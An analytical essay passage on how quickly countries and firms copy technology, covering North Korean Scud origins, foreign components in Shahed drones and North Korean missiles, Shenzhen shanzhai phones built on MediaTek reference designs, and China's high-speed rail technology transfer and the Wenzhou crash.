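Schiller (2012), in *Characterizing the North Korean Nuclear Missile Threat*, a report for the RAND Corporation, tested five hypotheses about the programme against the available data. Markus Schiller, a German missile engineer, found that the most plausible was one he called "Bluff". He had already set out much of the reasoning with a colleague. Schmucker and Schiller (2010), in *The DPRK Missile Show*, argue roughly as follows:

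1. New missiles often fail. Even experienced developers see about half of their early test flights fail, and they still need at least a dozen flights before a missile is ready. Early Soviet and American programmes needed about 100.
2. North Korea launched three Scuds in 1984 and one in 1986 (they count fewer than Bermudez does).
3. Iran then fired large numbers of the missiles without any known problems.
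4. So somebody else must have done the testing, and the missiles were really Soviet ones.

The statistics support the first half of this. If three of six test missiles worked, the 95 percent confidence interval for the missile's true reliability runs from about 12 to 88 percent, and a cautious buyer would not order 90 missiles on that basis.

Schmucker and Schiller also point to physical evidence. In 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a North Korean ship carrying Scuds to Yemen, and the missiles matched Soviet ones down to the Cyrillic markings. Soviet factories had made many thousands of Scuds by the time production ended in 1987, the year North Korea's exports rose sharply.

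Elleman and Werk describe three past attempts to copy missile technology. The Soviet Union took five years to copy the German V-2, with help from German engineers, documents and a production line. China took more than five years to successfully test its copies of two Soviet missiles, even with Soviet documents and scientists. Iraq largely failed to copy a Soviet missile engine, although it had between 50 and 100 examples to measure.

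### The case against a Soviet supplier

In *Why So Few Nodong Tests?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control analyst Joshua Pollack gave several other reasons for the small number of tests. He was writing about the Nodong, a larger North Korean missile, but most of his reasons also apply to the Hwasong-5. North Korea already had experience with missiles, it might accept lower reliability than other countries, and outsiders might have missed some launches. Its customers' launches could also count as tests. Iran launched dozens of the missiles in its war, though only after it had agreed to buy them.

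North Korea later showed that it would accept very low reliability. According to Wertz and Lewis, it appears to have deployed the Musudan, a missile based on a Soviet submarine weapon, without any flight tests. When it finally launched some in 2016, probably only one worked. 38 North's *Reliability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2019) likewise found it credible that North Korea would deploy intercontinental missiles after very little testing. But the Musudan's failures also support Schiller's argument, because a country that could copy Soviet engines well should not have had so many.

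Schiller has a harder time explaining motive and timing. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Is North Korea Capable Of?* (2009), Pollack notes that Soviet missile specialists began moonlighting in large numbers only around 1990, as the state's money ran out. But North Korea was already supplying missiles to Iran by 1987. Anyone providing them from Soviet stocks at that time would probably have needed official approval, and Moscow was arming Iraq, the country they were aimed at. Moscow could have had a devious reason to approve the supply, but nobody has produced a record of it.

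The Soviet Union copied the American Sidewinder missile in about two years, so Schmucker and Schiller overstate the difficulty when they conclude that reverse-engineering missiles is impossible. The Sidewinder is much simpler than a ballistic missile, but successful copies of ballistic missiles may be rare because few countries have tried to copy one without help.

### Evidence that could settle it

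Much of the evidence in the dispute fits both explanations.

| Observation | If North Korea made the missiles | If it resold Soviet ones |
|---|---|---|
| Few test flights | Possible, if it accepted a high risk of failure | Expected |
| Cyrillic markings | Possible, since some copiers reproduce markings | Expected |
| Complaints about quality from the United Arab Emirates, which bought up to 25 | Expected | Possible, if the missiles were old |
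| Parts made after Soviet production ended in 1987 | Expected in later missiles | Hard to explain |
| Soviet records of a transfer | None | Likely to exist somewhere |

Cyrillic markings are weaker evidence of Soviet manufacture than they seem, because copyists sometimes reproduce the original markings, as the German company Mauser did when it copied the British Sten gun. Production figures don't settle where the missiles were made either. Bermudez estimates that output reached eight to ten missiles a month in 1987–88, but he bases this partly on the number exported. If those missiles came from Soviet stocks, they are not evidence of the factory's output.

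The best test would be to take some of the missiles apart. According to Bermudez, the Emirates never put theirs into operation and still had them in storage in 1998. An investigator could look for dates on the parts and compare the metals with those in Scuds known to be Soviet-made. The investigator would need to check the engine, guidance system and body separately, because North Korea could have made some of these and bought others.

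Such a mixture seems the most likely answer, at least for the early missiles. It would explain their good performance without assuming that Moscow shipped complete weapons to Iraq's enemy. It would also mostly fit Bermudez's account, since he allows for Soviet engines in the prototypes and guidance sets bought covertly from countries that had Scuds.

Later events have made "bluff" a poor description of North Korea's missile programme as a whole. Nautilus Institute's *Political rocketry* quotes Schiller's conclusion that every launch depleted a limited arsenal and gave North Korea no real experience. But North Korea flew intercontinental missiles in 2017 and released a picture of 28 intermediate-range missiles in one factory in 2023, and Russia has since fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine.

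North Korea may still have needed help to get that far. In *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program*, Schiller (2019) sees signs that Russian engineers had worked directly on the programme and that outside support may have continued after a pause in the 2000s. American officials said in 2017 that North Korea could make its own engines. Theodore Postol, an emeritus professor of technology policy, takes a middle position, arguing that Russian engineers founded North Korea's rocket engineering and that North Koreans then learned to innovate for themselves.

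North Korea's newer missiles are unlikely to settle the argument, because Russia now openly helps North Korea. The commander of American forces in Korea said in April 2025 that Russia was sharing more missile-related technology and expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*.

### Foreign parts in the Shahed-136

Investigators have had far more wreckage to examine from the Shahed-136, the Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia began firing at Ukraine in September 2022. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence officers had removed 52 components from one drone and traced 40 to 13 American companies. The other 12 came from companies in Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Taiwan and China. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, inspected several types of Iranian drone and linked 82 percent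 of the components it identified to American companies.

These counts exaggerate how foreign the drone is, since they cover mainly electronics and leave out the body and the warhead. An American brand on a chip also does not mean that an American company sold it to Iran. Conflict Armament Research traced the piston engine to a German design that Iran had obtained illicitly almost twenty years earlier. Iran copied the engine but bought the chips, which made sense because chips were easy to get and would have been much harder to copy.

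Sanctions have not stopped these purchases because most of the parts are ordinary commercial products. A factory that built 10,000 drones a year with 100 foreign chips in each would need a million chips a year, while the world's chipmakers shipped more than a trillion in 2021. A distributor in Hong Kong or Dubai can order that many without attracting much notice, and if a government blacklists the distributor, the buyer can set up another company. The buyer can also often switch to a similar chip from another maker.

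North Korea's supply line can be quick. Conflict Armament Research examined a North Korean missile that struck Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 and found more than 290 foreign electronic components. It concluded from the dates on them that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. At least one part therefore went from its factory to North Korea, into a missile and on to Ukraine in about ten months.

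Sanctions still cause delays and raise costs. Middlemen charge more, some parts are fake, and engineers who substitute parts may need to repeat tests. Large items are also harder to hide than chips. Wertz and Lewis report that North Korea imported six heavy vehicles from China in 2008 and turned them into missile launchers. In 2018 its leader ordered mass production of launchers at home and allotted money for the foreign components of 70 of them. Wertz and Lewis find it hard to say how much sanctions have slowed development of the missiles themselves. North Korea did get intercontinental missiles, but it took three decades and several false starts.

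By 2025 Russia was the largest producer of the Shahed drone, having bought the design and received Iranian help. Ukrainian intelligence put Russian output at about 2,700 a month. President Zelensky said that the 496 drones in one attack that October contained about 100,000 foreign parts, or roughly 200 each, so sanctions had not cut off Russia's supply of such parts. By February 2026 American forces were using their own Shahed-like drone, LUCAS, against Iran.

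### Missiles and drones compared with aircraft and engines

None of the times below is counted from a known order to copy a weapon, so they are rough guides to how long each country went without a copy.

| Weapon | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small missiles (North Korea) | Samples from Egypt, 1974 | In service, late 1970s | 3–5 years |
| Toophan (Iran) | Revolution, 1979 | Production, by early 1988 | Up to 9 years |
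| Hwasong-5 (North Korea) | Scuds from Egypt, 1976–83 | Full production, 1986 | 3–10 years, if it was a copy |
| RQ-170 derivative (Iran) | Capture, 2011 | Shot down in use, 2018 | 6 years |
| F-5 derivative (Iran) | Revolution, 1979 | Reported flight, 1997 | 18 years |
| Musudan (North Korea) | Likely access to Soviet know-how, about 1992 | First successful flight, 2016 | 24 years |
| J85 engine (Iran) | Revolution, 1979 | Copy displayed, 2016 | 37 years |

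Most of the missiles and drones took much less time to copy, partly because of Iran's priorities. Iran still had American F-5s to fly, and it put much of its effort into missiles and drones because it could not hope to match its opponents' air forces. A missile can also take decades to copy if its engine is difficult, as the Musudan did. Its Soviet engine was far more advanced than the Scud's.

Buying parts also helps much less with a jet engine. A trader can supply the chips for a drone, but nobody sells the J85's hot parts as ordinary commercial goods. A fighter's engine also has to survive hundreds of hours of use. China needed decades to make the Rolls-Royce Spey at home, even with the maker's help, so isolation can't be the only reason engines take so long. But the J85 is smaller and simpler than the Spey, and Iran still did not display a copy until 37 years after the revolution. Lack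 of outside help probably accounts for some of those years, though we can't tell how many without knowing when Iran's engineers started work.

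## Shenzhen phone clones and the market for ready-made parts

In the 2000s, thousands of firms around Shenzhen in southern China made cheap mobile phones from parts that anyone could buy, much as Iran built its drones around foreign chips. People called these phones *shanzhai*, which means "mountain fortress" and suggests bandits. Many looked like a Nokia or an iPhone, and many of their makers had no licence. A new model could go from idea to shipment in about two months, faster than almost any copy of a weapon. But the firms had bought most of what copiers usually have to work out for themselves.

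### From the chip to the market stall

*Platforms, Network Effects and Small Business Dynamics in China* (Ding and Pan, 2011) divides phone development into five jobs: designing the chip, the software, the circuit board and the casing, and managing the project. Nokia, Motorola and Samsung once did all five themselves, but in Shenzhen separate firms did them.

The chip usually came from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that had made chips for DVD players. When MediaTek brought its first phone chip to mainland China in 2003, the established brands doubted its quality, and small firms did not know how to design a phone around it. So MediaTek did most of the design for them, supplying the chip with software and a reference design, a worked example of a circuit board that customers can adapt. A design house that MediaTek set up to promote the chip needed three to four months to develop a phone, while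 design houses using other companies' chips usually needed six to nine months and sometimes a year.

About 500 design houses turned the reference design into finished circuit boards. They sold the boards to firms called integrators, which chose the phone's features, ordered a casing, bought a screen and camera, and assembled the phone or paid a factory to do it. Several integrators could buy the same board, and mould-makers sold ready-made casings in the same way. *深圳山寨手机生产体系的起源和竞争力分析*, Pan, Liu and Yuan's study of the Shenzhen industry with data to early 2011, reports that buyers could find a ready-made board and casing imitating almost every best-selling Nokia. At the peak, a single popular design might have had more than a hundred customers.

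Integrators sold many of their phones through the Huaqiangbei electronics markets in central Shenzhen, which had about 30,000 stalls and attracted about 10,000 professional buyers a day. Many integrators made about 2,000 phones of a new model, tried selling them there, and paid for official approval only if the phones sold well.

### How long a new phone took

Pan, Liu and Yuan give the best evidence on timing. They follow a phone, which has a small touch screen, a camera and a music player, from the choice of features to shipment.

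| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Design the board and make samples, while others prepare the casing | 20 |
| Test the samples and fix faults | About 10 |
| Buy parts and prepare for production | 15 |
| Make the boards, then assemble and test the phones | 10–15 |
| Total | 55–60 |

An integrator that started with a ready-made board skipped the first step and needed only 35 to 40 days. Official approval or better quality added at least 20 days. These times include series production, because they end with the first shipment and the smallest usual order was 5,000 boards. Interviews in the same study give similar figures. A large design house said a new board took it a month to a month and a half, or about two months if the design was complicated.

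The phone in the example cost $27 to make. The board, screen and camera accounted for $18 of that, and the casing and other structural parts for $2.50. Shops sold it for 350 to 450 yuan, or roughly $52 to $68. *China loves its knockoff cell phones* (Barboza, 2009) reported typical shop prices of $100 to $150, although firms could make some phones for as little as $20.

Starting up was cheap too. An official of a Shenzhen phone association said that a million yuan, about $150,000, was enough to develop and sell a phone, and a sales manager at a component maker told Barboza that "a company with five guys can do it." The biggest financial risk was buying a private mould for the casing, at 150,000 to 300,000 yuan, which an integrator could avoid by using a shared one.

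### How many firms and how many phones

The Shenzhen Semiconductor Industry Association estimated the number of integrators at about 2,000, of which 1,650 had no more than 30 employees. Only about 350 firms had a government licence to make phones. *Tech Trend*, a 2009 post on the Bunnie Studios blog, repeats a much lower hearsay estimate of 300 shanzhai organisations in Shenzhen.

Most of the phones probably came from larger firms, although people usually link shanzhai with tiny workshops. The association put 50 integrators in its top group, each shipping at least 500,000 phones a month. Together they would have shipped at least 300 million a year. Even if some of the 50 were established brands, the 1,650 smallest firms can't have accounted for most of the output.

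Estimates of total output also vary, partly because researchers define shanzhai differently. The market research firm iSuppli counted phones sold in China without official approval and exports without a proper brand. Its figures for 2008 and 2009 are in Circuits Assembly's *Shades of Gray China Cellphone Market Causing Concern* (2009), and its 2010 figure is in eWeek's *Business in China's Mobile Phone Gray Market Slowing* (2010). Electronics360's *Global Cellphone Gray Market Continues to Decline* (2013) gives the 2011 figure from IHS, which by then owned iSuppli. CCID Consulting, a Beijing firm, had a higher estimate for 2008, according to 3G4G Blog's *Shanzhai Mobile Phones* (2009).

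| Millions of phones, all estimates | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSuppli, later IHS | 101 | 145 | 228 | 250 |
| CCID Consulting | 150 | – | – | – |
| Ding and Pan | – | – | Over 400 | – |

In 2010, suppliers sold Chinese manufacturers 590 million chips for GSM phones, the most common kind. Ding and Pan subtracted 184 million for the ten largest local brands and counted the rest as shanzhai. Their count includes many licensed firms that iSuppli left out, so the two totals do not really conflict. None of the figures is precise. In 2009 iSuppli expected the market to peak at 192 million phones in 2012, but its estimate for 2010 was already well above that.

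### Huang's account of gongkai

Shanzhai firms also shared designs that nobody had formally released. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer who blogs at Bunnie Studios, calls this *gongkai*, from a Chinese word for "open". He chose the term to distinguish the practice from open-source design, in which the owner grants a licence. In gongkai, engineers openly share documents that may be copyrighted and marked "confidential".

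Huang began looking into this after he bought a complete phone for $12 in a Shenzhen market. In Bunnie Studios' *The $12 Gongkai Phone*, he describes taking it apart and finding only two main chips, one of them a MediaTek chip that cost about $2. He writes that anyone who read some Chinese and knew the right websites could download circuit diagrams, board layouts and software for a similar phone, although MediaTek itself would not have returned his calls.

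MediaTek gained from the sharing, because anyone who used the documents had to buy its chips. A licence cost about $200,000, and only 134 customers had one. Other design houses bought chips from traders and got the software from friends and former colleagues at licensed firms. Ding and Pan think MediaTek tolerated this as a form of marketing. Improvements spread in much the same way. A Beijing design house was the first to work out how to run two SIM cards in one phone, and the feature became standard as engineers changed jobs. Huang also heard that firms shared their parts lists and improvements and shut out anyone who cheated.

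The documents helped people use the chip without explaining how it worked. Huang judges in Bunnie Studios' *From Gongkai to Open Source* that the documents were enough to assemble a phone and customise its menus, but not to install a different operating system. Some makers did not customise the menus properly. The $12 phone, for example, prompted its owner to plug in headphones to use the radio, although it had no headphone socket.

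Huang and a colleague then did some reverse engineering on another MediaTek chip so that they could run their own software on it. Working out how to connect it was fairly easy, because the documents named its pins and they could trace the wiring in phones they had taken apart. The software was much harder, because they had to reconstruct everything from the programming tools to the applications. They did not expect to understand the whole chip after a year of part-time work. An integrator could bring out a new phone in two months because it did not have to do any of this reverse engineering.

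### What the integrators copied

Most shanzhai phones were not artifact-only copies like those made of aircraft and missiles. A phone that looked like an iPhone could have a completely different board, chip and operating system inside. Pan, Liu and Yuan estimate that once the industry had matured, 20 to 30 percent of its products were direct copies, 50 to 60 percent were clearly imitations, and 10 to 20 percent were mainly original. Even the direct copies could perform very differently from the phones they resembled.

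The geometry stage was short because mould-makers only had to reproduce the outside of a popular phone and leave room for the board. Nobody had to trace the original's circuits. The materials stage was mostly ordering standard parts. If a part ran short, another supplier usually had it, and leftover stock was easy to sell.

Other companies had also done the hardest work of the process stage. An integrator that bought a chip benefited from the chip factory's experience without learning to make chips, which are among the hardest products to copy. Specialist factories mounted the components on the boards. Many had learned to do this by making earlier products, such as pagers and video disc players, which Shenzhen firms had also built from ready-made designs.

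Buying the chip also spared the integrator much of the qualification work. Licensed design houses reported software faults to MediaTek, which passed the fixes on to its other customers, so each new phone benefited from testing on earlier ones. The integrator still had to check that its combination of parts worked, but it usually made only one or two trial batches, compared with three or more for a phone that had to pass official tests.

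The Shenzhen firms were therefore fast mainly because of their supplier base. Shanghai also had skilled engineers, since it had about 200 design houses, including some of the country's largest. Yet the owner of an export firm told Pan, Liu and Yuan that around 2006 it took at least 15 days longer to bring out the same phone in Shanghai than in Shenzhen, because Shanghai's suppliers were less well organised, and that the gap was still ten days in 2011. This is one businessman's recollection, but the difference is large for a product that took about 60 days to bring out in Shenzhen.

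Shenzhen's failures are even better evidence that fast copying depends on ready-made parts, because the same city, with many of the same suppliers and business people, was much slower when one or two essential parts were hard to get. Local firms repeatedly tried to make digital cameras the way they made phones, but Japanese companies controlled the zoom lenses. Fewer than 30 firms in the region made cameras, and they produced only about 10 million of the more than 100 million sold worldwide each year, mostly the cheapest models. Netbooks (small laptops) also failed, partly because the established computer industry controlled the processors, memory and disks.

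### Quality, tests and taxes

Some of the speed and low cost came from skipping safeguards. Official testing cost about 250,000 yuan, and most integrators did only their own tests. Electronics360 reports that unapproved phones often contained smuggled chips and fake handset identification numbers. Many makers also avoided the 17 percent value-added tax.

Customers bore some of the risk. In 2009 China's industry ministry warned that radiation from shanzhai phones usually exceeded the legal limit, and Chinese state media reported that a phone had exploded in a man's shirt pocket and severely burned him. Huang could find no second protection circuit on the battery of his $12 phone. The president of a Shenzhen phone association said that failure rates had fallen to a tenth of their early level by 2010. Even if that is right, we can't tell how reliable the phones were, because Ding and Pan do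 not give the original rate.

Skipping the tests doesn't account for most of the speed. With the extra trial batches and official approval, the phone in the example would still have taken only about 80 days, or somewhat longer if approval was slow.

The integrators also depended on what MediaTek chose to put in its chips. A manager at a large design house complained that this left little room for original work and led to nearly identical products. The firms had less success with more demanding devices. In early 2011 an industry veteran said none of the Chinese imitations of Apple's iPad gave users even 80 percent of the original's experience.

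### From shanzhai to brands

About a third of the integrators left the business or went bankrupt between the end of 2010 and the middle of 2011. IHS estimated that total output still grew in 2011, so the surviving firms must have been making more phones each. Output then fell to 221.5 million phones in 2012. Customers increasingly wanted smartphones and known brands, and the government was cracking down on illegal phones. Shine's *Copycat handset sales set to peak* quotes an iSuppli analyst who thought some makers might switch to tablets.

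Some shanzhai firms had already built their own brands. G-Five became one of the world's ten largest phone makers in 2010, four years after it began, with most of its success in India. Tianyu and Gionee became well-known brands in China. Simcom, a design house that had sold boards to shanzhai firms, began designing phones for Lenovo and Japan's Sharp. Indian distributors used Chinese suppliers to launch brands such as Micromax, and Indian brands had about a quarter of their home market by 2010.

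OPPO, which shipped 95 million smartphones in 2016, would be the most impressive example of a former shanzhai producer, but it is unclear whether it was one. Ding and Pan list it among the former shanzhai producers. Pan, Liu and Yuan name only Tianyu, Gionee and Guohong as having shanzhai origins among China's ten largest phone brands of 2009, though OPPO was also in the top ten. OPPO's use of MediaTek's ready-made designs doesn't show that it began as a shanzhai producer, because all ten brands used them, including Huawei.

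Ding and Hioki's *A study of technology platform-driven global value chains* lists the ten largest smartphone makers for 2011 to 2016, and Tianyu, Gionee and G-Five are not among them. The leading Chinese firms then did more of their own design and worked closely with the American chip designer Qualcomm. Ding and Hioki argue that ready-made designs had given firms in the 2000s little chance to learn. Because the parts fitted together so easily, the chip supplier had little reason to pass on tacit knowledge, and fierce competition left firms little money for research. But engineers and managers who later moved to larger firms must have benefited from their experience of designing boards, organising suppliers and selling phones, even if their old employers disappeared.

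## High-speed trains in China, learned from their makers

When China's railway ministry began buying foreign high-speed trains in 2004, it required the sellers to teach Chinese factories how to build them, whereas MediaTek had sold Shenzhen's phone makers a finished chip and taught them little about how it worked. Within three years, Chinese-built trains of Japanese design were carrying passengers, and within six, the factories had a much faster model of their own. But China already had a large rail industry that had built fast trains before, so it is hard to tell how much of this progress came from the teaching.

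### The China Star

The ministry started promoting high-speed rail in 1990, and by the early 2000s Chinese factories had built several fast trains without foreign designs. *Railroaded into a Fast-Train Technology Trap*, a ChinaFile article by a reporter at the business magazine Caixin, describes their problems. The Lanjian, which ran between Guangzhou and Shenzhen from 2001, broke down so often that it was sometimes idle. Another train ran for only six months before glitches and high costs ended its service.

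The best known was the China Star. A team under the engineer Liu Youmei designed it for 270 km/h, and on a test run in late 2002 it reached 321 km/h, a Chinese record. But its brakes and electrical system had problems, and it had not shown that it could run at high speed every day for years. Experts at a forum in 2003 found "a significant gap" between it and advanced foreign trains, including in reliability.

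Liu Zhijun, who became railway minister in March 2003, dropped the project and decided to buy from abroad. Someone who attended the forum told Caixin that Liu had invited only the experts he needed and that the choice was political. The train's faults seem to have been real, but nobody found out how long its designers would have needed to fix them. Zhang Shuguang of the railway ministry thought China might have needed more than a decade to catch up by itself (Barrett 2014, *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*), but he was defending the ministry's policy, so this is weak evidence.

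### One buyer and four sellers

In June 2004 the ministry invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h. A foreign company could bid only if it had agreed to transfer its technology to a Chinese manufacturer. It also had to accept a Chinese brand on the trains and hand over any later improvements. Most of the work went to factories owned by CSR and CNR, the two state groups that dominated Chinese train-making.

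| Foreign maker | Order | Trains | Original design | Speed of the technology | Name in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki (Japan) | October 2004 | 60 | E2 Shinkansen | 200 km/h | CRH2A |
| Alstom (France) | 2004 | 60 | New Pendolino | 200–250 km/h | CRH5 |
| Bombardier (Canada) | 2004 | 40 | Regina | 200–250 km/h | CRH1A |
| Siemens (Germany) | November 2005 | 60 | Velaro | 300 km/h | CRH3C |

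Under the Kawasaki contract, the Chinese side took on more of the work in stages. Kawasaki finished three trains in Japan and sent another six as kits for Chinese workers to assemble. CSR's Sifang factory in Qingdao then built the remaining 51.

As the only buyer, the ministry could make the sellers compete against one another. Hitachi and another Japanese company refused to sell their technology, but Kawasaki agreed to sell over their objections. Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train plus €390 million for the technology, and lost the first round. It returned in 2005 with lower prices, and according to ChinaFile it eventually cut the technology fee to €80 million. Kawasaki's trains, which were slower, cost about 155 million yuan each.

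According to *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016), the contracts normally had the foreign company and its Chinese partner adapt the design to Chinese conditions together. The contracts also gave the partner blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training for its engineers, but not the principles behind the design or the data that supported them.

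That omission mattered little as long as the factory built the same train. But engineers can't tell from a drawing of a bogie (the wheeled frame under each end of a carriage) designed for 200 km/h which dimensions to change for 350 km/h. Ma Yunshuang, CSR Sifang's technology director, told Xin (2011, *Safeguarding train technologies*) that after the transfer the company did a lot of reverse engineering, analysing and testing every part. Its engineers already had the drawings and the training, and were taking the train apart to learn why its designers had made it that way.

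### Faster trains and a larger network

| Milestone | Date | Time since the Kawasaki contract |
|---|---|---|
| New trains enter passenger service, at up to 250 km/h | April 2007 | 2½ years |
| CSR's first 300–350 km/h train leaves the factory | December 2007 | About 3 years |
| CRH380A, with a design speed of 380 km/h | 2010 | About 6 years |
| Fuxing series, running at 350 km/h | 2017 | About 13 years |

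CSR stopped working with Kawasaki in 2008 but kept building trains. Ma estimated that the company spent more than 100 million yuan developing the CRH380A, ten times what it had spent on earlier trains. His team tested a prototype for months on newly built lines, sometimes from three in the morning until the following afternoon. The team also spent over a year learning to make the large sections for a light, strong body, because the Japanese had wanted to sell these rather than teach CSR to make them.

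Ma's figure probably leaves out most of the research. In February 2008 the railway and science ministries began a joint programme to develop trains capable of 350 km/h or more, and the science ministry put in nearly 10 billion yuan. The World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* traces the Fuxing to this programme, which brought together 25 universities, 51 laboratories and engineering centres, and more than 10,000 engineers and technicians.

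The network grew just as quickly. China opened its first 350 km/h line, between Beijing and Tianjin, in August 2008, and by the end of 2017 it had over 25,000 km of high-speed line, about two-thirds of the world's total. Its high-speed trains covered about 40 million km in 2007 and more than a billion in 2017, so the annual distance doubled roughly every 26 months. Getting the first trains into service took two and a half years, only a fifth of the total time needed to reach that level of use. Much of the other ten years went on building track.

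### Patents after the transfer

Lin and colleagues tried to measure how much the transfer helped Chinese engineers invent things of their own. They took Chinese patents from 1996 to 2011 and used railway yearbooks to identify which technologies the foreign companies had transferred. They then compared cities with CSR or CNR factories to cities without them.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because patenting was rising everywhere. Between 2004 and 2010 rail-related patents grew more than sixfold in the cities with these factories, but they also grew almost fivefold elsewhere. The researchers therefore used a triple difference:

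effect = (*R*₁ − *O*₁) − (*R*₀ − *O*₀)

Here *R*₁ is the growth of patents in the transferred technologies in cities with the factories, and *O*₁ is the growth of patents in other technologies in the same cities. *R*₀ and *O*₀ are the same quantities for cities without the factories. Subtracting *O*₁ corrects for cities becoming more inventive in general, and subtracting *R*₀ corrects for growth in the transferred technologies across the country.

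The effect was a 42 percent increase in patents. It was larger for utility models, which cover modest changes to a product's shape or structure (38 percent), than for full inventions (27 percent). When the researchers left out CSR, CNR and the ministry's approved suppliers, an increase of about 20 percent remained, so other firms and institutions had learned something too. As a check, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time treating a random set of technologies as the transferred ones, and found a significant increase in only three runs.

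The method accounts well for general trends, but less well for the 2008 research programme, which funded many of the same technologies and worked with many of the same companies. Some of the 42 percent may be due to that funding. The study also compares transferred technologies with untransferred ones, not with technologies that engineers had to learn from a finished train. It is good evidence that the teaching helped, but it doesn't measure how many years the teaching saved.

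A later version of the paper, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), found that nearby firms also gained in productivity and revenue. These gains depended most on how similar a firm's technology was to the transferred technology, not on whether the firm bought from or sold to the industry. The researchers take this to mean that firms need to know a good deal before they can absorb foreign technology.

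### Copies or new designs

Kawasaki came to regret the deal. Harada Takuma, who had worked on it, told Fitzpatrick (*Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?*, 2013) that the licence allowed China to use the technology only at home. In 2011 Kawasaki's chairman threatened legal action if China's international patent applications broke the agreement, according to China Economic Review's *China denies Japanese rail patent infringement claims*. The company had backed down by April 2013. An Alstom executive claimed that about 90 percent of the high-speed technology used in China came from foreign partnerships or equipment.

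The ministry's spokesman replied that Chinese engineers had developed everything in the patent applications independently, as CNIPA's *Rail Patents 'Do Not Violate IPR'* reports. According to Xin, CNR and a railway research academy had filed most of the 21 applications, while Kawasaki's former partner CSR was still considering its own. Kawasaki may therefore have been objecting largely to patents from companies it had not taught. But ITIF still accused Chinese train-makers of benefiting from stolen intellectual property in *Heading Off Track* (2021).

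Whether CSR's engineers designed anything new is a separate question from whether CSR broke its licence. In defence of the CRH380A, Ma argued that CSR had to change the bogie for 380 km/h because Kawasaki had designed it for 200 to 250 km/h. China's tracks also rest on concrete slabs rather than loose stone, and its tunnels are wider than Japan's. The team also redesigned the nose, which cut air friction by 5 percent.

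A Siemens engineer told Caixin that the CRH380 was really a Siemens train with a reshaped nose. Two families of train shared that name, so this does not directly contradict Ma. CSR developed the CRH380A from Kawasaki's technology, while CNR, whose Tangshan factory had learned from Siemens, developed the CRH380B. The engineer was probably talking about the CRH380B.

The CRH2A was a foreign design under a Chinese name. The CRH380A can't have been a simple copy, since Kawasaki had not supplied a train that fast, but its designers started from one that already worked. Even Ding, Chen and Liu, who wrote *Research, development and prospect of China high-speed train* (2020) from the factory that built the CRH380A, list importing and absorbing foreign technology as the first stage of their own progress. The six years to the CRH380A therefore include both learning a foreign design and changing it.

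### Bearings and brakes

Seven years after the first contracts, Chinese train-makers were still importing bearings, axles, weather-resistant steel plate and high-tension cables. A ministry official told Xin that Chinese industry could not yet make them durable enough.

Bearings are hard to make for much the same reasons as the case-hardened gear. A wheel 0.9 metres across turns about 350 million times in a million kilometres, and small flaws in the bearing's steel can start cracks that take most of that distance to grow. A test bearing run day and night at the equivalent of 300 km/h takes almost five months to reach a million kilometres. Having the drawings for the whole train does not shorten that test, and the company that sells the train may have bought its bearings from another company.

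In 2004 the Chinese government let the German company Knorr-Bremse build its own factory in Suzhou for critical brake parts without transferring any technology. By 2012 Knorr-Bremse had supplied 80 percent of the brake components on China's high-speed trains. So a part can count as Chinese-made even if no Chinese company knows how to make it.

In 2019 the World Bank described China as having a complete industry for making railway equipment, with high-speed trains that cost a third to a half as much as foreign ones. An industry can be complete in this sense and still use foreign bearings in its bogies, so the description does not show how much China's trains depended on imported parts in 2026.

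### The Wenzhou collision

On the evening of 23 July 2011, during a thunderstorm, one high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172.

Railway Gazette summarises the official findings, published that December. A fuse failed in the control equipment at a nearby station, and the equipment began sending a false green signal and stopped detecting trains on one stretch of track. The first train halted there for more than seven minutes while the control centre's display showed the line as clear. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, sent the second train on.

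According to Han (2012), the investigators also found that the institute responsible for the equipment had never set up a formal development team or carried out a full assessment. The ministry had then let railway staff install the equipment before anyone had tested it enough, so it went into service without finishing the qualification stage.

Ordinary running would not have made up for the missing tests. *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents* gives the equipment's required safety level as SIL4, the strictest of four. Under international standards, that means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To demonstrate this with 90 percent confidence just by running the equipment, engineers would need about 230 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 26,000 years for a single unit. Instead, they have to work out how it could fail and then cause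 those failures on purpose. Pulling the fuse on a test bench might well have revealed the fault in an afternoon.

The faulty equipment belonged to a signalling system that Chinese engineers had developed after studying the European one, and the investigators also blamed poor management and the staff's handling of the emergency. The collision is therefore not evidence that Chinese-built trains were worse than the originals. But it does mean that the dates on which China put its railway equipment into service understate how long the programme would have taken with proper testing.

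The government admitted that it had expanded the network too quickly. Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, report that the ministry lowered train speeds, added safety checks and reviewed its construction plans. Construction also slowed because the ministry was short of money.

### How much time the help saved

The first Kawasaki-designed trains took about 30 months to go from contract to passenger service. The Soviet air force accepted its first Tu-4 33 months after Stalin's order, with no help from Boeing. The three-month difference must understate the value of Kawasaki's help, because Stalin's engineers had priority over nearly everything else and started with an engine that was already well along in development. The Chinese factories were filling a commercial order, and they could start with trains and kits from Japan.

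Other cases of technology transfer went much worse. The J-7 fighter, whose transfer the Soviet Union cut short, took seven or eight years to reach even slow production. China had the rights and machinery to make the Rolls-Royce Spey engine but still needed decades to make it at home. Trains were easier partly because they have no part as difficult to make as a turbine blade and partly because China could keep buying the bearings.

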